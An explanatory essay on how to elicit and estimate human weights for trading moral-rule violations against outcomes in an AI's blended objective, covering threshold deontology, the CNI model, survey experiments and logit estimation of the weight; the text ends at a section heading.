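# Eliciting human trade-off weights between moral rules and outcomes for AI objectives

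## What it means to weigh a moral rule against an outcome

A blended objective is a single score that an artificial agent uses to rank its possible actions. The score adds up the good an action would do and subtracts a penalty for each moral rule the action breaks. It suits a designer who wants a system to bring about good results, but not to lie, steal or injure for a slight net gain. The formula does not specify how large the penalty should be. One proposal is to measure it from human judgment, by giving people moral choices or observing the choices they already make, and working out how much good they require before they accept breaking the rule.

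Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rule such as the one against killing may be broken when the stakes are high enough, and how high they must be. Their arguments settle much about what the penalty for breaking a rule means but little about how large it should be.

### The formula

The blended objective takes this form:

score = outcome value − λ × violation

The weight λ (lambda) is the amount of good needed to justify one unit of violation. Suppose that an action breaks a rule once and saves n people, that doing nothing breaks no rule and saves nobody, and that each life saved counts as one unit of good. The action then scores n − λ, and doing nothing scores 0. If λ = 5, the action scores −1 when n = 4, so the system does nothing, and +1 when n = 6, so the system acts. The two options tie at n = 5, which is called the indifference point. An investigator can therefore measure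 a human respondent's λ by finding that person's indifference point.

If the broken rule is the one against killing, the formula should count the victim's death only once. Here, the outcome value counts only the people saved, and the penalty covers the victim's death. A λ of 5 therefore includes one unit for the loss of a life, which any accounting would include, and four more because the agent did the killing. A designer who instead subtracts the victim's death from the outcome value needs a λ of 4 to get the same behaviour, so two studies that report 5 and 4 may agree.

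For the rule to constrain the system, the penalty must apply only to the system's own violations. Philosophers call such a requirement agent-relative. Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless the agent murders someone else. With two hostages, a formula that penalised every murder, whoever committed it, would give two penalties for refusing and one for complying, so the system would comply however large λ was.

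### Units on both sides

A λ of 5 has no clear meaning unless both sides of the trade-off have units. The outcome value may be a plain count, as above, or a score from a model trained on people's moral judgments, which takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good the result is. Such a score has no natural unit. Multiplying every output by ten leaves the model's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but λ must also grow tenfold to keep the system's behaviour the same. A learned score may also flatten out, so that a thousand lives rate only a little above a hundred, and then a fixed λ no longer corresponds to a fixed number of lives.

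A designer can similarly choose how to measure violations: record each as present or absent, count one for each victim, or grade it by degree. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) grades them, giving each norm a satisfaction function that replaces "permitted" or "forbidden" with a real-valued degree of compliance. If a misleading half-truth counts as 0.3 of a lie, then at λ = 5 it weighs as much as losing 1.5 units of good.

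How violations are counted changes what the system does. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, distinguish a threshold on the ratio of lives saved to lives ended from a threshold on the difference between them. Counting one violation per victim, with weight λ, gives a ratio rule, because the score is positive only when the number saved divided by the number killed exceeds λ. With λ = 1.5, a system would kill one to save two, and would also kill 100 to save 200. Subtracting a fixed penalty of ten per act from net lives saved gives a difference rule. The system would then refuse to kill one to save two (a net gain of one) but would kill 100 to save 200 (a net gain of 100). Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, see some reason to favour the ratio, since trading 100 lives for 200 looks like a hundred separate trades of one for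 two.

A constant ratio also causes problems at large scales. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina proposed using mathematical threshold functions to decide when an act may infringe a moral constraint, a close precedent for the blended objective. In reply, Wonnell (2011) doubted in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* that moral judgment is linear. Someone might hold that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, which implies λ = 1,000. If a bomb would kill 10 million people and save the other 7 billion, that weight gives a score of 7 billion minus 10 billion, which is negative, so the system would let everyone die. Few people who accepted the first judgment would accept the second, so a weight measured on small numbers may not hold for large ones, even when the rule is the same.

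### Three positions a weight can express

If λ equals the ordinary weight of the harm, only outcomes count. In the killing case, λ = 1 and the system acts as soon as n reaches 2. For a broken promise that hurts nobody, λ would be zero. This is consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. A standard objection is the case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five, where the system would operate because the score is 5 − 1 = 4.

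Absolutism, at the other extreme, holds that the rule applies whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this the Kantian response to catastrophe, after Kant's remark that it would be better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. No finite λ can express absolutism, because a large enough n would outweigh it. *Bounded Morality* (2026) instead writes rule-based ethics as a hard barrier, where a plan that satisfies the rules keeps its ordinary value and any other plan gets minus infinity.

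A barrier of that kind gives no guidance when every available plan breaks a rule, since all of them score minus infinity. *Absolutist AI* (2023) avoids this by having the agent first compare options by how far they uphold its duties, and use the value of outcomes only to break ties. Killing two people is then worse than killing one, and no amount of good compensates for either. The drawback is that, in its strict form, this ordering lets even a tiny difference in the risk of a violation override any difference in outcomes. Almost every real action carries some risk of harming someone, so a strict agent would do little except minimise small risks.

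An agent can follow absolute rules without doing worse at its task. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), which compares several agent designs on rescue tasks, a rule-following agent finished 81.3% of its assigned tasks, while an "Amoral" agent that considered only the task finished 72.6%. The Amoral agent took shortcuts through hazardous cells and lost time at each one. An agent that combined utilitarian and rule-based reasoning broke no norms and rescued more victims than either kind of reasoning did alone. Results like these provide little information about λ, because when keeping the rule is also the better way to do the task, every positive weight leads to the same action. Different weights can be distinguished only when the rule and the outcome conflict.

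Threshold deontology, an intermediate position, holds that a moral rule binds until the good at stake passes some threshold. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended it in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). As Larry Alexander describes it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough people would be saved, the prohibited act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. In the formula, this position corresponds to any finite λ above the harm's ordinary weight.

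Most defenders put the threshold high. Moore expected that almost no decision facing a real interrogator would reach it, and Thomas Nagel offered fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on killing an innocent. But the structure does not require a high number, as Nelkin and colleagues point out, and λ = 5 is as much a threshold as λ = 5,000. Cook (2017) argues in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* that a view with low thresholds gives consequences too much weight to deserve to be called deontology, though the name matters little to a designer.

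Whether the threshold varies from rule to rule matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every duty, from a sliding scale, on which graver wrongs need more to justify them. On a sliding scale, stepping on a baby requires far more justification than stepping on a snail. The blended objective is a sliding scale, since the designer can give each rule its own λ or grade the violations. The same entry reports an argument, which it credits to the economist Amartya Sen, that sliding-scale threshold deontology may recommend exactly the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent itself does. Some deontologists see this as a threat to their view, and it is also why a score can imitate a rule.

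A blended objective can differ from threshold deontology once the threshold is passed. As threshold deontology is usually stated, "consequentialism takes over" when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the threshold is fifty lives, and one plan kills one person to save 60 while another kills two to save 62. If only consequences now count, the second plan is better, with a net gain of 60 lives against 59. A blended objective with λ = 50 still subtracts 50 for each killing, so it scores the first plan at 10 and the second at −38, and chooses the first. Because the two approaches agree about killing one person and differ only over killing a second, a survey that asks only about single killings cannot show which approach a respondent has in mind.

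### The objection that any threshold is arbitrary

Alexander objects that nobody can say where the threshold lies, or why. If it takes more than two lives to justify a killing, is the number 20, or 200, or 2,000? Ellis gives the most careful version of the objection. In his example, Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Someone who thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right must think the verdict changes somewhere in between. But no difference between saving 26 lives and saving 27 seems able to explain a change from wrong to right. Ellis thinks the difficulty arises because the wrongness of murder is supposed to be intrinsic, while the case for committing it rests entirely on results. He concludes that the two have no common measure.

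He also argues that appealing to wise judgment only relabels the problem, because a judgment must be based on considerations. He adds that vagueness does not help either, because saying that the act gradually turns from wrong to right somewhere between 50 and 60 is no less arbitrary than naming 57.

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replied to Alexander, who had treated the threshold as a foreign part added to save deontology from disaster cases. Moore argues that the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold: the more stringent obligation prevails. Below the threshold, the duty not to kill is more stringent, and above it, the duty to avert the catastrophe is. The threshold is the point where their order changes, as n − λ changes sign at n = λ. This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are alien to deontology, but it doesn't establish where a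 threshold lies. Moore accepts that "stringency" still needs an account that does not beg the question, and without one a designer can't use his principle to set a value for λ.

Alexander's second worry is more practical, and for a machine it is an engineering problem. If a case falls one life short of the threshold, the agent could make the killing permissible by endangering one more person, who would then be among those saved. A system with λ = 5 facing n = 5 could raise its score from 0 to 1 this way if it recalculates the number of people at risk after each step. The manoeuvre fails if the system scores the whole plan against the starting situation, because the sixth person was safe at the start and adds nothing to the outcome value.

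Two constructive proposals remain for setting the number itself. In one, Ellis suggests treating moral requirements like laws. A speed limit exists to protect life and limb, and that purpose gives officials some idea of when a driver rushing a heart patient to hospital may exceed it. The purpose fixes a reasonable range, and the legislator picks a point within it by convention. A designer can use this approach wherever a rule serves a measurable purpose, but it doesn't help someone who believes that killing is wrong in itself.

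Cook accepts that the two considerations have no common measure and relies on people's considered judgments instead. He replaces the single threshold with a range. Between, say, Act 50 and Act 100, killing and refraining are both permissible; beyond that, killing is obligatory. The range starts where people's intuitions, on average within a culture, become uncertain, and ends where they become clear again. A blended objective based on his view would need two weights for each rule and some instruction for the cases between them.

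### Why designers look to human judgment

Cook's proposal is in effect a research programme, and it explains much of the appeal of elicitation. A designer has to set λ one way or another. Leaving the penalty out sets λ to the weight the harm already has as an outcome, a hard constraint makes it infinite, and any other value is somebody's choice. Theory gives the form of the weight but not its magnitude, which can be estimated from people's answers about particular cases. Wonnell adds a political consideration, though he was writing about law. Officials have so much freedom to decide which acts to constrain and when the constraints yield that they can reach whatever conclusion they wanted beforehand. A weight that comes from a published procedure leaves a developer less room to do the same.

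The evidence comes from four sources. In pairwise comparisons, respondents see two options and judge which is morally better. In conjoint designs, researchers randomly vary several features of the options so they can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the number of lives. Mass dilemma surveys, such as the Moral Machine website, present cases of this kind to very large numbers of people. Researchers can also infer a weight without asking questions, by observing what people do when keeping a rule means giving something up.

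A weight must pass three tests, whatever its source. First, it must be stable, so a person's answers should not imply λ = 5 today and λ = 50 next month. Second, it must transfer between settings. A weight elicited with trolley problems is of little use in a hospital if the same people would apply a different one there. Third, it must have moral authority. Ellis thought that even unanimous agreement on the number 50, with no reason behind it, would be a mystery and could not settle the moral question. Ryazanov and colleagues are more hopeful and treat such judgments as evidence for moral principles, but they also deny that an act is permissible just because a majority thinks it is.

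## Writing questions that separate the rule from the outcome

Most research on moral trade-offs uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming some people is the only way to save others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Researchers have usually interpreted a refusal to divert it as respect for the rule against killing. But a person may also refuse because the number of deaths makes little difference to them, or because they dislike intervening in anything. An investigator who assigns a large λ to every refusal will overstate the rule's weight.

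### What a refusal can mean

Process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, has respondents answer both the standard dilemma and a version in which the harmful act makes the outcome worse, such as a killing that leads to more deaths than doing nothing. Researchers then estimate U, the chance that a person goes by the outcome, and D, the chance that the person rejects the harm when not going by the outcome. The chance of rejecting the harm is (1 − U)D in the standard dilemma and U + (1 − U)D in the other version, so subtracting the first from the second gives U.

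Suppose two people each refuse 40% of the standard dilemmas. The first also refuses 90% of the harmful acts that make matters worse, so U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. The second refuses only 50% of those acts, so U = 0.1 and D = 0.44. The first cares far more about both harm and results, but their answers to the standard dilemmas don't show the difference. Conway, in a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* with Guy Kahane, describes real groups that differ in this way. People high in psychopathy accept sacrificial harm more often than others, which looks like concern for the greater good, but process dissociation shows that they score lower on both U and D. People who care a great deal about being moral score high on both, and most of that pattern disappears when researchers look only at the standard dilemmas.

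A weakness remains, because the rule forbids acting in both kinds of case. Someone who never likes to act will look like someone who respects the rule. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, which introduced the CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction). They added cases in which a rule requires action, such as stopping another person from doing harm. In the model, a respondent goes by the outcome with probability C. Failing that, the respondent follows the rule with probability N. If neither settles the matter, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Multiplying along these branches gives the chance of acting in each type of case:

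| Rule | Outcome of acting | Chance of acting | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Better | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Forbids acting | Worse | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Requires acting | Better | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Requires acting | Worse | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 | 0.14 |

In an invented example, respondent A has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. Respondent B has the same C but N = 0 and I = 0.8, so B ignores rules and mostly prefers to do nothing. They answer identically whenever the rule forbids acting, and process dissociation would give both a D of 0.8. Only cases in which a rule requires action show that B ignores it.

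C and N are probabilities estimated from cases in which acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and they do not measure λ, the number of lives that offset a violation. Reversing the cases can still help estimate λ if the investigator also varies the number of lives. Suppose a respondent subtracts λ for breaking the rule and a further κ (kappa) for intervening at all. In the standard dilemma, acting saves n people and scores n − λ − κ, so the respondent is indifferent at n = λ + κ. In a reversed dilemma, doing nothing breaks the rule but saves n more people, so the respondent is indifferent at n = λ − κ. If a person's indifference points are 7 and 3, then λ = 5 and κ = 2, whereas a survey that used only the standard dilemma would have put λ at 7.

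### The dispute over reversed cases

That calculation assumes that the rule weighs the same in both versions. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argue that it usually does not. In one standard case from the CNI studies, a surgeon considers killing a patient to give the organs to others, and in the reversed case, the surgeon considers stopping a colleague from doing so. Most people hold that the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to prevent a killing. If the duty to intervene weighs only 3 for the respondent above, the reversed tie falls at 1, and the calculation gives λ = 4 and κ = 3, which wrongly counts some of the difference between the two duties as a dislike of acting.

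Reversing a case can also change its consequences. Overruling a colleague may provoke retaliation or weaken a line of authority, and the colleague may have known something the respondent doesn't. Baron and Goodwin also object to treating a bias against action as separate from following rules, since "first, do no harm" is itself a rule, and anyone who applies it consistently will often refuse to act. A designer has to decide whether reluctance to act is part of what makes killing worse than letting die, in which case κ belongs inside λ, or a general habit of leaving things alone, in which case a system that inherits it will also be passive when no rule is at stake.

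Baron and Goodwin's most useful evidence concerns how people read the cases. The CNI model relies on answers that go against both the rule and the outcome, because the parameter I appears in the equations only when multiplied by (1 − C)(1 − N), the probability that neither the outcome nor the rule determines the answer. In one of the original studies, about 30% of answers went against both in the cases where rule and outcome agreed. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many of these respondents disagreed with the experimenters about what the rule was. They gave 100 members of an internet panel five scenarios, two of them from the original set, and also asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. In the two original scenarios, between 26% and 40% of respondents went against both the rule and the outcome as the experimenters had classified them. By the respondents'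 own classifications, between 4% and 9% did.

In one of those scenarios, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone pays a ransom. The experimenters took the rule to favour paying, since paying saves the victim, but one respondent wrote that ransoms should never be paid. An investigator who codes this person's refusal as breaking a rule for the sake of the outcome records a violation when the respondent was following a rule.

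Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, replied that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not their conscious thoughts. It had fitted the data adequately in 21 of 23 published studies. N was above zero in every study they had run, except in a subsample selected for high psychopathy. They agreed that a general preference for inaction can be a form of rule-following, but argued that it is still a distinct pattern worth measuring. They also rechecked their scenarios and recommended dropping the ransom case, in which changing the rule had no effect in six of eight studies and the wrong effect in the other two. Without it, 23 of their 24 original comparisons came out the same.

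This is a reasonable defence of using the model to compare groups. It is a weaker defence of using it to estimate a weight, because a scenario can shift the average answer in the expected direction even when a sizeable minority misreads it. Baron and Goodwin (2021) make this point in a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, and add that a model can fit well and still misestimate the quantities of interest.

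A better kind of question uses a rule that favours neither action nor inaction. Suppose a health provider can give all its members a simple cancer test that will save 1,000 lives, or give a randomly chosen half a more expensive test that will save 1,100. The rule here is equal treatment. Researchers can make either test the existing plan and ask whether to switch, without altering the rule. Someone who prefers the equal plan whichever test is the default gives equal treatment more weight than 100 lives. When Baron and Goodwin ran cases of this sort, answers that went against both the rule and the better outcome largely disappeared, and the researchers could still estimate both a bias towards inaction and the balance between rule and outcome.

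The rule against killing has no such neutral version, so for that rule the two versions can at best put bounds on κ. For any rule, an investigator can ask people which option they think breaks it. Asking a separate group is safer, because Baron and Goodwin suspect that people adjust their reading of a case to match the choice they have just made.

### What the penalty multiplies

Once respondents and investigator agree on what counts as a violation, the investigator has to decide how to count several at once. Suppose an act kills k people and saves s. As in the earlier examples, a flat penalty per act makes it acceptable when the difference s − k exceeds λ, and a penalty per victim makes it acceptable when the ratio s/k exceeds λ. (The flat version counts the victims' deaths in the outcome. If it left them out, killing 99 people would count no more than killing one.)

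Questions with a single victim cannot distinguish a flat penalty from a per-victim penalty. A flat penalty of 4 and a per-victim penalty of 5 both allow killing one person when the act saves more than five. With ten victims, the flat penalty requires saving more than 14 people and the per-victim penalty more than 50. A survey therefore needs at least two values of k, the number of victims, and with three or more it can also check for a mixture. Someone who applies a fixed penalty a for killing at all, plus b for each victim, is indifferent when the number saved is s = a + bk. The flat rule has a = 4 and b = 1, and the per-victim rule has a = 0 and b = 5.

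Ryazanov and colleagues tested which rule fits people's judgments. In Study 1, they asked 110 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, about a plan that would kill bystanders to save people from a terrorist attack. Each person read one version and rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that the plan should or should not go ahead. If any rating above zero counts as acceptance, 27% accepted killing 99 to save 100, 48% accepted killing one to save two, and 80% accepted killing one to save 100. The first two plans each save one more life than they take, so a pure difference rule would treat them alike. Their average ratings differed significantly (−2.23 and 0.11), but the difference between their acceptance rates was not significant in this small sample.

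Study 2a used the same wording but fixed the ratio at two lives saved for each person killed. It had 135 respondents. Killing one person to save two was acceptable to 49% of those who read about it, compared with 48% for killing ten to save 20 and 59% for killing 100 to save 200. Study 2b repeated the comparison with 129 people and a more detailed scenario, in which a man can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. The shares who accepted this were 80%, 80% and 77%. The difference between lives saved and lives lost had no detectable effect in either study.

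The samples were large enough to detect only medium to large effects, and the researchers say the null results are not very informative on their own. The rise from 49% to 59% in Study 2a could be chance, or it could reflect a modest fixed component in people's penalties. A comparison between studies is more persuasive, because 80% accepted killing one to save 100 but 59% accepted killing 100 to save 200, although the net gains are almost the same (99 and 100 lives). A per-victim penalty is the better starting point for a designer, at least up to a few hundred lives, with a fixed term included so that later data can correct the model.

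The change of scenario mattered far more than the hundredfold change in scale. Across the three versions, about 52% accepted the trade in the terrorist scenario and 79% in the missile scenario, at the same ratio of two to one. If these figures are read as weights, the median respondent's λ is close to 2 in the terrorist scenario, and about four in five respondents have a λ below 2 in the missile scenario. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the first scenario as abstract and the second as concrete, and note that earlier research also found people more willing to act in concrete scenarios. But the terrorist plan also works only if the bystander dies, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect of stopping the missile. Many philosophers think intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen, so respondents may have been applying two different rules. To find out, an investigator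 would have to vary the amount of detail separately from whether the death is a means or a side effect.

Real decisions also involve risk, so a penalty could scale with either the number of people an act might kill or the number it is expected to kill. In Study 3, with 616 people, a 1% chance of killing 100 to save five was about as acceptable as certainly killing one to save five (92% and 86%). Across all the combinations they tried, the researchers found no effect of the probability of harm once the expected number of deaths was fixed. This supports scaling the penalty with expected deaths. But the probability of saving people did matter. In Study 4, with 603 people, 93% accepted killing one person to save five for certain, but only 44% accepted it for a 1% chance of saving 500. A λ measured with certain rescues will therefore be too low for uncertain ones, unless the outcome value includes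 a discount for risk.

### The form of the answer

The information a case provides depends on the answer format. A single choice gives only a bound. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five, for example, has a λ of at least 5. A price list puts several such choices on one page, with the number saved rising from row to row, and the row at which the respondent switches brackets the weight. Someone who refuses at five and accepts at ten has a λ between 5 and 10. Investigators can also ask directly for the smallest number of lives saved that would justify the act, which gives a point estimate in one question. Ratings such as those of Ryazanov and colleagues measure confidence, so the investigator must still find the number of lives at which the rating crosses zero. The more detailed formats look more efficient, but people may adjust their answers to look good, and may do so differently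 in each format.

In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (2024), Bénabou, Falk and colleagues tested this with real money by offering 697 participants at the University of Bonn a choice between cash for themselves and a €350 donation to a tuberculosis charity in India, enough to treat five patients and, on average, save one life. Some participants made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others completed a price list on which the cash rose from zero to €200 in steps of €10, and their choice in one randomly drawn row was carried out. In the low-visibility condition, not even the experimenter could link a choice to a person. In the high-visibility condition, participants knew they would have to read their decisions aloud to a committee that would rate how prosocial they were.

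When visibility was low, 59% chose the donation instead of €100 in the single choice and 48% did so on the price list. When visibility was high, 63% chose the donation in the single choice and 72% did so on the list. Each gap fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.065 and 0.070), but the difference between the two gaps was significant at the 1% level. In another version with 366 people, a voucher for the university shop replaced the donation. The results did not differ significantly between the formats in that version, which suggests that the moral content of the choice produced the effect.

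Their explanation is that the same exaggeration costs less on a price list than in a single choice, so a list makes it more tempting to look generous when many people are watching. If someone privately values the donation at €60, choosing it over €100 in a single choice costs them €40. On the price list, claiming to prefer the donation at every price up to €100 matters only if the random draw lands between €60 and €100. That happens about one time in five and costs €20 on average, so the expected cost is only €4. Even claiming to refuse every price up to €200 has an expected cost of about €49.

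In the model, a price list reveals people's true values if they care little enough about their image, as they may when few people are watching. Everyone who donates in a single choice looks equally generous, so a small exaggeration is enough to join the group. A list shows exactly where each person switches, so someone who values the donation at €60 would have to match the most generous participants to be taken for one of them. The slight gain in reputation doesn't justify that much exaggeration, so the person answers honestly.

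An investigator should therefore prefer an anonymous price list, and should not compare a weight from a public list with one from a private single choice. In the model, though, only the chance of having to pay limits exaggeration, and a hypothetical dilemma about killing carries no such risk. It is also less obvious which answer looks good in such a dilemma, since some audiences admire a refusal to kill and others admire saving the larger number. Bénabou and colleagues treat a stated number as equivalent to a price list in their theory, but their experiment covers only lists and single choices, and it leaves open how image affects ratings.

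### Whether to force a choice

All of these formats usually force people to choose one option. The logit model, the standard method for fitting weights to pairwise comparisons, treats hesitation as noise around a single score. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person judges an automated decision rule by several priorities. Each has its own authority, and they may conflict with no settled way to trade one against another. A person who wants to save as many people as possible and also to protect their family may have no answer when the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers. The same person may have no answer when asked whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because nothing is at stake. If the investigator forces a choice in both cases, the answers may look equally random.

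A single λ has the same limitation. When n − λ is near zero, the formula treats the options as tied, whether the person is torn between two serious considerations or cares about neither. The difference matters to a designer because the system may have reason to hand the decision to a human when the person is torn.

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people resolve such conflicts arbitrarily, or by a habit the learning method does not expect. The learned preferences were much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. When simulated respondents could say they were undecided, the method needed considerably fewer questions, even if a single "undecided" answer covered both conflict and indifference. This makes sense because an undecided answer locates the region where the person's verdict changes, whereas a firm answer only bounds it.

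McElfresh and colleagues proposed several formal models of indecision in 2021. In some, indecision depends on how close the options' values are, and in others on how desirable the options are. In terms of λ, the closeness version means that a respondent accepts the violation when n − λ is greater than some margin δ (delta), refuses when it is less than −δ, and is otherwise undecided. Someone who refuses up to 50 lives, hesitates between 50 and 100, and accepts above 100 has λ = 75 and δ = 25. If the person hesitates because both options seem permissible, 50 and 100 are the two boundaries that Cook's range of permissible choices requires. Flanigan and Si instead trace indecision to a conflict between priorities, so in their account someone can be undecided even when one option has a much higher total score.

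An investigator can offer separate answers for "both are acceptable", "I am torn" and "it makes no difference to me". At the least, the data should separate undecided answers from judgments against acting. Ryazanov and colleagues counted a rating of exactly zero as a judgment against acting when computing acceptance shares. This is harmless for comparing scenarios but would raise an estimate of λ.

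Flanigan and Si also object that people can have holistic priorities, which concern the decision rule as a whole. Allowing indecision does not address this objection. Suppose a system faces 20 emergencies, in each of which it can kill one person to save six. A respondent with λ = 5 approves every time. But the same respondent may object strongly if all 20 victims belong to the same minority, while accepting 20 deaths spread across the population. How someone with this concern for proportionality judges one case depends on what the system does in the others. Each question shows only one case, so people with this concern and people without it can give identical answers. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot detect the most strongly holistic priorities, even when the investigator already suspects they exist.

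The blended objective also cannot account for disproportionate harm across decisions as long as it scores each action separately. A designer could add a penalty for such harm, but would have to set its size using questions about whole patterns of decisions. For instance, respondents might compare two systems after seeing a summary of whom each would harm over a thousand cases. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities, in text and through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their pairwise answers. They support this approach with formal results and simulations, but have not yet shown that people can state their priorities accurately enough for it to work.

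### People who refuse every trade

Some respondents reject the violation at every number on offer. In the experiment by Bénabou and colleagues, 26% of participants given a price list chose the donation over every amount up to €200 when visibility was low, and 44% did so when it was high. The researchers call such people "observationally deontological", because they behave as if no price would move them. In their model, people who weigh costs and benefits can give the same answers if they care enough about how they look. The researchers regard the 26% as an upper bound on the share of true absolutists, since some of those who refused €200 might have accepted more.

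If a person refuses at every row, the investigator should record only that λ exceeds the largest number on the list. Recording that number as the person's weight would understate it, and recording infinity would assume an absolutism that the person may not hold. The investigator can follow up with larger numbers and then ask whether any number would be enough. No finite λ can represent the answer of someone who still refuses.

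The investigator should also ask respondents for their reasons. In Baron and Goodwin's panel, one person faced with an infected student and a dangerous medicine proposed flying in specialists from her home country. Such a respondent has rejected the scenario, so the refusal is not evidence of how much weight they give the rule.

The way researchers code refusals to trade can greatly change the average weight they report. Suppose seven of ten respondents have weights of 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8 and 10, and the other three refuse every trade on a list that ends at 100. The mean weight is about 5 if researchers drop the refusers and about 34 if they count each refuser as 100. If the list ended at 1,000 and they counted each refuser as 1,000, the mean would be about 304. The median of all ten is 6.5 with either list, because it depends only on the refusers' weights being higher than the rest. Once half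 the sample refuses, the median also depends on the coding, so a study should report the share of refusers and the highest value on the list along with any weight.

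## Estimating a weight from pairwise choices

People who answer a dozen dilemmas about killing one person to save others rarely switch just once from refusing to accepting as the number saved rises. Someone may accept at six lives, refuse at seven and accept again at eight. No single weight λ reproduces all three answers, so an investigator needs a model that allows for error, usually the logit model, to find the λ that fits best.

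### From choices to a ratio

The logit model assumes that a respondent compares two options by their scores, makes a random error in doing so, and picks whichever seems better. The chance of accepting a violation then rises smoothly with its score advantage:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β(outcome) × n + β(rule) × v

Here n is the number of extra lives the violation saves and v is the number of extra violations, which is 1 in the simplest case. The investigator estimates the two β (beta) coefficients. For most people, β(outcome) is positive and β(rule) is negative.

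The respondent is indifferent when z = 0, because the chance of accepting is then 50%. With v = 1, this happens when n equals −β(rule) divided by β(outcome). The indifference point is λ, so:

λ = −β(rule) / β(outcome)

Suppose that a respondent's answers give β(outcome) = 0.4 per life and β(rule) = −2.0. Then λ = 2.0 / 0.4 = 5, and the model predicts these answers:

| Lives saved | z | Chance of accepting |
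|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 88% |

Statistical software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded answers most probable. With the coefficients above, the probability of a refusal at two lives is 77% and that of an acceptance at ten is 88%, so the probability of both answers is about 68%. The software tries other values until it can't raise the probability of the whole set of answers.

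Only the ratio of the coefficients has a moral meaning, because z can be rewritten as β(outcome) × (n − λv). The part in brackets is the score from the blended objective, and β(outcome) determines how closely the person's choices follow it. A second respondent with coefficients of 0.1 and −0.5 also has a λ of 5, but accepts 43% of the time at two lives and 62% of the time at ten. This respondent places the same weight on the rule as the first but chooses less consistently. Flanigan and Si prove more generally that, in linear models, multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the predicted choice probabilities, provided the assumed level of noise changes to match. A larger rule coefficient in one group than in another is therefore no evidence that the group cares more about the rule. The rule coefficient also includes any dislike of intervening, unless the survey contains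 reversed cases.

The Bradley-Terry model is the logit model written for comparisons between whole options. Each option i has a positive strength p(i), and the chance of choosing i over j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Setting each strength to e raised to the option's score gives the logit formula. When the options differ in many ways, the investigator can make the score a weighted sum of their features. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the coefficient for lives then gives that feature's exchange rate with lives. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, fits a Bradley-Terry model of this linear form, with 24 moral features, to each of 137 countries' answers on the Moral Machine website.

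### How much the data pin down

The sampling error of a ratio depends on the errors of both its parts. Suppose that each coefficient in the example has a standard error of 20% of its value and that the two errors are independent. The relative standard error of the ratio is then √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, so the standard error of λ is about 1.4. The approximate 95% interval is 5 ± 2.8, or 2.2 to 7.8.

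A system using the bottom of that interval would kill one person to save three, while one using the top would refuse to do so for fewer than eight. When between three and seven lives are at stake, the data are not enough to tell which action the respondent would endorse, and a designer who just enters 5 hides that uncertainty from later users. The designer could ask more questions in that range, have the system refer such cases to a human, or choose a value within the interval for a stated reason. For instance, the designer might choose a value near the top because wrongly breaking the rule seems worse than wrongly keeping it.

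The symmetric interval is only an approximation. Because β(outcome) is the denominator of λ, underestimating it slightly raises λ by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers λ. Fieller's method allows for this asymmetry and gives an interval of 2.8 to 9.1 for the same figures. If the data cannot rule out a β(outcome) of zero, the interval has no upper limit, because the respondent's choices may not depend on the number of lives.

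Assuming independent errors also overstates the uncertainty in λ when every question offers a single violation. Both coefficients are estimated from the same answers, so if one is too large in magnitude the other usually is too, and their ratio varies less than either. If the example respondent answers 130 questions spread evenly over one to ten lives, the standard errors are about 20% for β(outcome) and 23% for β(rule), but the errors have a correlation of about −0.9, and the interval for λ is roughly 4 to 6. With only 20 questions, or one short session with one person, the interval is roughly 2.5 to 7.5, which is nearly as wide as the one from 2.2 to 7.8. Investigators should calculate the interval from the full covariance of the estimates, which standard software provides.

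### Respondents who never accept

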